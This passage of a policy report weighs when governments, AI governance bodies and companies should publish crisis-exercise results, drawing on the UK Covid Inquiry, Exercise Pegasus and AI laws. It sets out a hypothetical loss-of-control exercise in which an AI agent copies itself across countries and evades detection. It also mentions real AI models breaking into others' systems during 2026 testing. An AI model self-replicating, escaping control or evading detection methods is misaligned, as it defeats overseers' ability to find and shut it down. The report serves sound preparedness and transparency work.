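Publishing only part of the results may be the riskiest option. If organisers release a death toll without the assumptions behind it, people can easily repeat the figure but will struggle to check it. If they black out pages, suspicious readers can imagine anything underneath. Organisers can reduce the first problem by stating beside each alarming figure that they chose it and why. This won't persuade someone who already believes in a plot, but it gives journalists and worried relatives an explanation to quote.

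AI exercises are likely to meet the same suspicion. Companies and governments rehearse cyberattacks so often that a real one will sooner or later resemble a recent scenario. If the organisers have published that scenario with its date and assumptions, outsiders can compare it with the attack. If the scenario leaks after the attack, the organisers will have to explain both the resemblance and the secrecy.

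## What should AI governance bodies publish, and when?

Recommendation 7 in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* is perhaps the most developed publication rule for exercises. It covers every civil emergency exercise that the UK's four governments hold. Within three months of an exercise ending, the government should publish a report summarising the findings, lessons and recommendations. Within six months, it should publish an action plan listing the specific steps it will take and the body responsible for each. These documents, along with emergency plans and guidance, should go into a single UK-wide online archive. The government may withhold a report or plan only for reasons of national security. Under this rule, the report on Exercise Cygnus would have come out by January 2017 and the action plan by April.

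An AI governance body could adopt most of this unchanged, but the action plan needs dates, which the Inquiry did not ask for. The Inquiry instead recommended that each government give its legislature a separate progress report at least every three years. That is too slow, because the board that was supposed to follow up Cygnus went a whole year without meeting, and a report every three years could have missed this.

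The archive would be open to "all involved in emergency preparedness, resilience and response". That includes hospitals but may exclude software companies and university researchers, who might be the first to notice a bad assumption in an AI exercise.

The exception, like the one Qureshi proposed, is too narrow to cover a private hospital's technical weaknesses. In its second report, the Inquiry recommended that governments publish technical advice during an emergency, but accepted more reasons for withholding material, including commercial confidentiality and personal safety. An AI governance body could start from that longer list and add unrepaired technical weaknesses.

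### The government's narrower promise

In its response, the UK Government (2025) agreed to publish findings and lessons, but only from "Tier 1" exercises. These are the largest national exercises and involve ministers or senior officials from across government alongside local responders. The government plans one a year from 2024 to 2028, so the promise covers about five exercises. The FlowGPT sessions, with fifteen to twenty officials in a room, would not qualify, and Exercise Alice, the one-day coronavirus exercise, probably wouldn't have either.

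The government also softened the deadlines. Under its guidance, best practice is to circulate a report within three months and agree an action plan within six, and officials can do both without publishing anything. The government warned that a Tier 1 exercise might need up to twelve months of debriefing, evaluation and review before its report became public. It widened the exception from national security to "justifiable reasons", with national security as one example. The Cabinet Office was still looking for a way to build the archive. The Scottish Government also limited its promise to Tier 1 exercises, but explicitly supported publishing action plans as well as reports.

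A twelve-month deadline for publishing is defensible for an exercise with thousands of participants, because dozens of organisations may want to check what the report says about them, but it is hard to justify for a small game. RAND began its four robot insurgency sessions in spring 2025 and published a full report by the autumn. Most AI exercises so far have been closer in size to RAND's than to a national pandemic exercise, so three months is a realistic deadline for them.

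### Exercise Pegasus

Exercise Pegasus was the first big test of the new promise. Before it began, Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th September 2025* (2025) recorded a commitment to communicate the findings as the Inquiry had recommended. Officials then simulated the emergence, containment and mitigation of a pandemic on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. About 6,000 professionals took part in each phase, and the organisers consulted 2,000 members of the public through surveys and focus groups.

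| Event | Date | Time since live play ended |
|---|---|---|
| Live play ends | 5 November 2025 | |
| Report due under the Inquiry's rule | 5 February 2026 | 3 months |
| Government publishes a pandemic strategy that uses early findings | March 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Action plan due under the Inquiry's rule | 5 May 2026 | 6 months |
| Guernsey summarises its own results | July 2026 | Nearly 9 months |
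| Government's own outer limit for a report | 5 November 2026 | 12 months |
| Full report promised | Winter 2026 | About 13 to 16 months |

The full report does not seem to have appeared by late November 2026, nearly ten months after the Inquiry's deadline. In its progress report on national resilience, the UK Government (2026) still aimed to deliver it in winter 2026. If the full report comes out between December and February, it will be ten to thirteen months past the Inquiry's deadline and up to four months past the government's.

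The government can partly defend its timing, because it planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026, and the Inquiry's deadlines run from "the conclusion of the exercise". If that phase finished at the end of August, a report in early December would be only days late. But on that reading, a department could postpone any deadline by adding another phase. An AI governance body that runs an exercise in stages should set a separate deadline for each stage.

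The delay is harder to excuse because ministers were already using the findings. The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* drew on early results from Pegasus and replaced the 2011 influenza strategy, which Public Health England had wanted reviewed after Cygnus. Findings good enough to shape a national strategy in March were presumably good enough for an interim report, with a warning that the final evaluation might change them. Without one, outsiders can't tell which parts of the strategy came from the exercise, or whether the government left out a finding it disliked.

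Parliament has had trouble getting a commitment to an action plan. Parallel Parliament's *Infectious Diseases* (2025) reproduces a question about whether the health department would meet the three-month deadline and publish such a plan. Ashley Dalton, a health minister, replied in December without promising one. She said that a report would follow "in due course" and that ministers would "actively consider" how to implement the findings.

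Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025* reports that a month later a minister told the House of Lords that the government had guaranteed one Tier 1 exercise a year and annual publication of the findings. In the same debate, a vice-president of the Local Government Association said local resilience forums had reported that they were clearer about their roles after Pegasus but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained. A council would want findings like this in an official report before it set its next budget.

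Some details of Pegasus became public quickly. On 4 November, the day before live play ended, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) disclosed that the scenario involved a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Guernsey, a self-governing island that took part, published a summary of its own results without waiting for the UK government. Guernsey Press' *Island takes steps to prepare in case of another pandemic* (2026) describes the summary, which appeared in a local annual report and noted strong cooperation between agencies and some areas that needed more work. Participants can publish their own lessons if the organiser has not forbidden it.

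### Ways to publish less, or later

The US Department of Homeland Security has published reports on its Cyber Storm exercises for two decades. It held the first exercise in February 2006 and released a public report that September. It held the second in March 2008 and released the report in July 2009. The first report described problems in general terms, such as the difficulty of recognising separate incidents as parts of a single attack. Such general descriptions give a legislator little to pursue. The Associated Press later obtained the specifics from other files.

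A government can also write a public summary with a classified annex. Britain's National Risk Register, for example, is the public version of a classified risk assessment. The same method would suit the national home defence exercise that the British government has promised for 2027, because much of what ministers decide in it will be secret, but local responders will also take part and will need the lessons. However, readers of the summary cannot tell whether the annex contradicts it.

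Governance bodies could also publish a finding after the weakness it exposes has been fixed, as software researchers do with vulnerabilities, but set a deadline. When the deadline arrives, someone outside the ministry should decide whether to keep the finding secret for longer.

Legislators could do this if they had a committee with access to secrets. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, examines classified material and publishes reports in which asterisks mark text removed for security reasons. The asterisks are useful because they show readers how much is missing. But a committee like this has many other subjects to cover, and few of its members could judge whether a technical detail about an AI model is dangerous.

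Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, usually a senior lawyer, sees secret material and reports publicly on how the laws are working. A similar reviewer specialising in AI exercises could read the full file, settle disputes about what to withhold, and check whether the action plan was on schedule. The Inquiry wanted a permanent independent body to assess the country's preparedness for emergencies, which could have taken on this work. The government agreed that independent advice was essential but said it would take more time to work out how to provide it.

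Erring towards openness has support in Parliament. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) told the government to "stop being squeamish" about threats and cited evidence that the public would respond to honesty with trust rather than alarm. The committee was writing about national emergencies in general, and it is uncertain whether people would react as calmly to a report on a runaway AI system.

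### What AI laws require

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York focus on what developers know about their models and what developers do when something goes wrong. The laws do not expressly require anyone to hold a crisis exercise or publish the results.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to document the tests. These are technical tests of the model, so a developer could pass them all without learning whether its managers know whom to call in an emergency. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to write a safety framework and a report on each model, and to publish summaries of these documents where needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

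California's SB 53 comes a little closer by requiring large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. However, a company can describe a procedure it has never rehearsed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar.

These laws also require developers to report real incidents, which is different from requiring them to share lessons. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The EU code's shortest deadline is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

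Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, whereas exercises are meant to find the gap earlier. The nine-hour wait in Exercise Heron would trigger none of these reporting duties, because no real hospital lost its bookings. Even a real attack like Heron's might not be reportable in California. The state's law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the other kinds of reportable incident mainly concern stolen models and models that escape control. If a test gets out of hand, the duty to report incidents and the duty to report exercise results can both apply. When AI models broke into other organisations' systems during testing in 2026, the AI companies had real incidents to explain, even though they had planned only an evaluation.

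Britain may soon require organisations to rehearse for emergencies. In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* called for regular stress tests across critical sectors. LBC's *UK 'seriously underprepared' for emergencies and threats* reports that the duty would be statutory and apply to both companies and public services. If Parliament creates it, ministers will have to decide whether anyone outside the organisations sees the results.

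Exercise organisers could copy one provision of SB 53. A developer may remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. If the US Army had done this with the 19 lessons from its AI exercise, Congress would at least know how many concerned military networks and how many concerned procurement rules.

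### A misuse exercise, item by item

If Exercise Heron ended on 30 June, the Inquiry's timetable would require the report by 30 September and the action plan by 31 December. The table shows who could release each item and what supporters of the three positions on publication would dislike about the arrangement.

| Item | Who could publish it, and when | Objection from those who want publication by default | Objection from those who want a summary | Objection from those who want confidential scrutiny |
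|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario outline | AI governance body, within a week | Others cannot rerun the game without the injects | An outline that names a real product could harm its maker | It may give criminals the idea |
| Technical detail | Not published; the cyber agency warns each hospital and supplier at once | Outside experts cannot check the game's realism | Some specialists need more than a summary gives them | With so many recipients, some of it will leak |
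| Decisions | Ministry, by 30 September, naming organisations but not people | Voters cannot judge individual ministers | In a small cell, the organisation's name identifies the person | Players will be more guarded next time |
| Weaknesses | Ministry, by 30 September for gaps in authority; after repair for technical faults | The ministry can delay the repair to delay publication | A gap in authority may still be open in September | Attackers learn where the response is slow |
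| Recommendations | AI governance body, by 30 September | Officials may have softened them | A precise remedy reveals the weakness | Ministers come under pressure before they have costed the options |
| Action plan | Ministry, by 31 December, with updates every three months | Secret steps appear only as a number | The dates show how long a gap will last | An inspector could check progress without public dates |

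The missing authority to order a shutdown is the most awkward entry, because the gap may still be open in September. Within weeks, the ministry could issue a temporary instruction naming one official to give the order, provided it has the legal power. The September report could then say that the gap had been temporarily closed, and a permanent rule could follow by March. If the ministry has not issued even a temporary instruction within three months, the independent reviewer should decide whether to publish anyway. There is a good case for publishing at that point, since keeping the gap secret has evidently not got it fixed.

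Technical faults take longer to fix. The ministry could write in September that some hospitals would need more than a week to restore their bookings and that it has told each of them. Patients and legislators would learn the scale of the problem without criminals finding out which hospitals to attack. A year after the exercise, the reviewer would check how many of the hospitals had made repairs and whether the ministry could safely publish more.

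The scenario outline can be published almost immediately, as it was with Pegasus, but without the injects if the organisers want to use Heron again. An outline with no more detail than "a downloaded model" would add very little to what criminals already know.

The action plan can include steps that the ministry cannot describe publicly. It might list eleven public steps and three confidential ones, with the date by which the reviewer will check all fourteen. Three months later, readers would know whether the confidential steps were late, without knowing what they were. People who favour publication by default would find this unsatisfying, but such a plan would have exposed the inactivity after Cygnus.

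The AI governance body often could not carry out this scheme alone, because the weaknesses in Heron are mainly the responsibility of a health ministry and a cyber agency. The participants should therefore agree in writing, before play begins, who will release each document, when the countdown to publication starts, and who settles disagreements. Players would then know, before they said anything, what would become public. If a ministry refuses to sign, the other participants at least learn its intentions before anyone finds an embarrassing weakness.

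### A loss-of-control exercise

Suppose an AI governance body runs an exercise in which a company's AI agent copies itself onto computers in several countries and officials can't tell which machines it has reached. The body could publish the scenario outline when the exercise ends. It should add that the designers assumed the agent could escape, since readers might otherwise mistake the scenario for a finding about a real model. People who favour publication by default would want the full script. Those who prefer a summary would mainly ask the body to use a fictional developer, while those who favour confidential scrutiny would worry about causing alarm.

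Technical detail calls for more caution here than in Heron. The exercise might produce methods for finding the agent's copies, or a list of signals that would reveal them. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a later model could learn this material from a published report. Nobody knows how much this would help a model evade detection, but no one could take the report back. The body should share the material in confidence with developers and an inspector, and review the restriction every year instead of promising a release date.

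Outside researchers would object that they are the most likely to find a flaw in the methods. The body could let some of them check the methods if they agree not to publish. This would also address the concern of people who support a summary, who accept the secrecy but doubt that officials can check their own methods. Supporters of confidential scrutiny would want to keep the group very small.

Within three months, the government could report what the players decided about its own powers, including who tried to disconnect a data centre and how long it took. It would have to be vaguer about foreign states. If the players asked China for help and expected a refusal, the report could say only that they asked another government for help. Advocates of full publication would reply that the other government most needs to read the details. Those who prefer a summary would fear that readers could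 guess the country, and defenders of confidentiality would prefer to leave the passage out.

When a weakness could take years to repair, the body should describe it publicly in general terms after three months instead of waiting for the repair. Physical off switches or an international agreement on shutdowns might take ten years, and legislators can't vote for either if they don't know about the need. RAND has already reported that players doubted the US government could switch off infected machines, so a saboteur would learn little from a ministry that admitted the same. Supporters of a summary would still want to remove the names of particular networks. Those who want only confidential scrutiny would answer that a ministry's admission confirms what a think tank's players merely suspected. That is true, but secrecy would leave the problem with officials who can't solve it alone.

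The AI governance body could publish its recommendations at the same time, but no single organisation could write the whole action plan. The developer, the cyber agency and each foreign government would have to publish their own steps, preferably within six months, much as Guernsey reported separately on Pegasus. Supporters of publication by default would complain that nobody is responsible for the whole plan, so the AI governance body should keep a public list of which partners have and have not published. Supporters of a summary would omit the dates for protecting backup communications. Defenders of confidentiality would object that publishing the plan weakens a government's negotiating position on a shutdown agreement.

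### An exercise run by a company

Freedom of information laws generally don't apply to private companies, so a company that rehearses a crisis can usually keep the results secret, as OpenAI has. Suppose a developer rehearses a crisis in which criminals bypass its safeguards and use its model to attack banks. The developer could adopt the following timetable voluntarily, or a legislature could require it.

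| Item | Who could publish it, and when | Objection from those who want publication by default | Objection from those who want a summary | Objection from those who want confidential scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario outline | Company, within a month | The company can choose its most flattering exercise | It may reveal an unreleased product | Customers may take it for a real incident |
| Technical detail | Not published; shared at once with the regulator and any developer with the same fault | Independent researchers cannot test the repair | The public cannot tell how serious the fault was | A competitor could misuse it |
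| Decisions | Company, within three months, as times and job titles | The figures leave out internal arguments | In a small team, job titles identify people | Staff may protect the company instead of experimenting |
| Weaknesses | Company, after repair or at six months, unless the regulator extends the delay | Six months is too long for customers at risk | Even a general description may guide an attacker | The regulator can enforce a repair privately |
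| Recommendations | Company, when it first sends them to any legislator | Earlier drafts stay hidden | Commercial plans may be mixed in with safety advice | Frank advice to officials becomes less likely |
| Action plan | Company, within six months | Nobody outside can verify it | Dates may expose unfinished safeguards | Shareholders may punish an honest company |

The most useful result to publish would often be a number, such as how long the AI company took to cut off the criminals' accounts. A bank could plan better if it knew whether this took forty minutes or two days, and the figure would not reveal how the criminals got round the safeguards.

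The company should publish its recommendations earlier than the rest. If a company uses an exercise to persuade legislators to adopt a particular rule, its critics should be able to see that exercise. Material that is safe to show a politician's staff is rarely too dangerous for the public, unless the company briefs the politician under formal secrecy rules.

A voluntary scheme would reward companies that publish only their successes. Each company should state how many exercises it held in the year, including those it otherwise keeps secret. A regulator that received the full reports could publish pooled results without naming anyone. Starting in 2027, California's emergency office must do this each year with incident reports. If pooled results showed that five developers had each needed more than a day to cut off a dangerous user, legislators would have grounds to set a time limit without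 any company first having to admit its own failure publicly.
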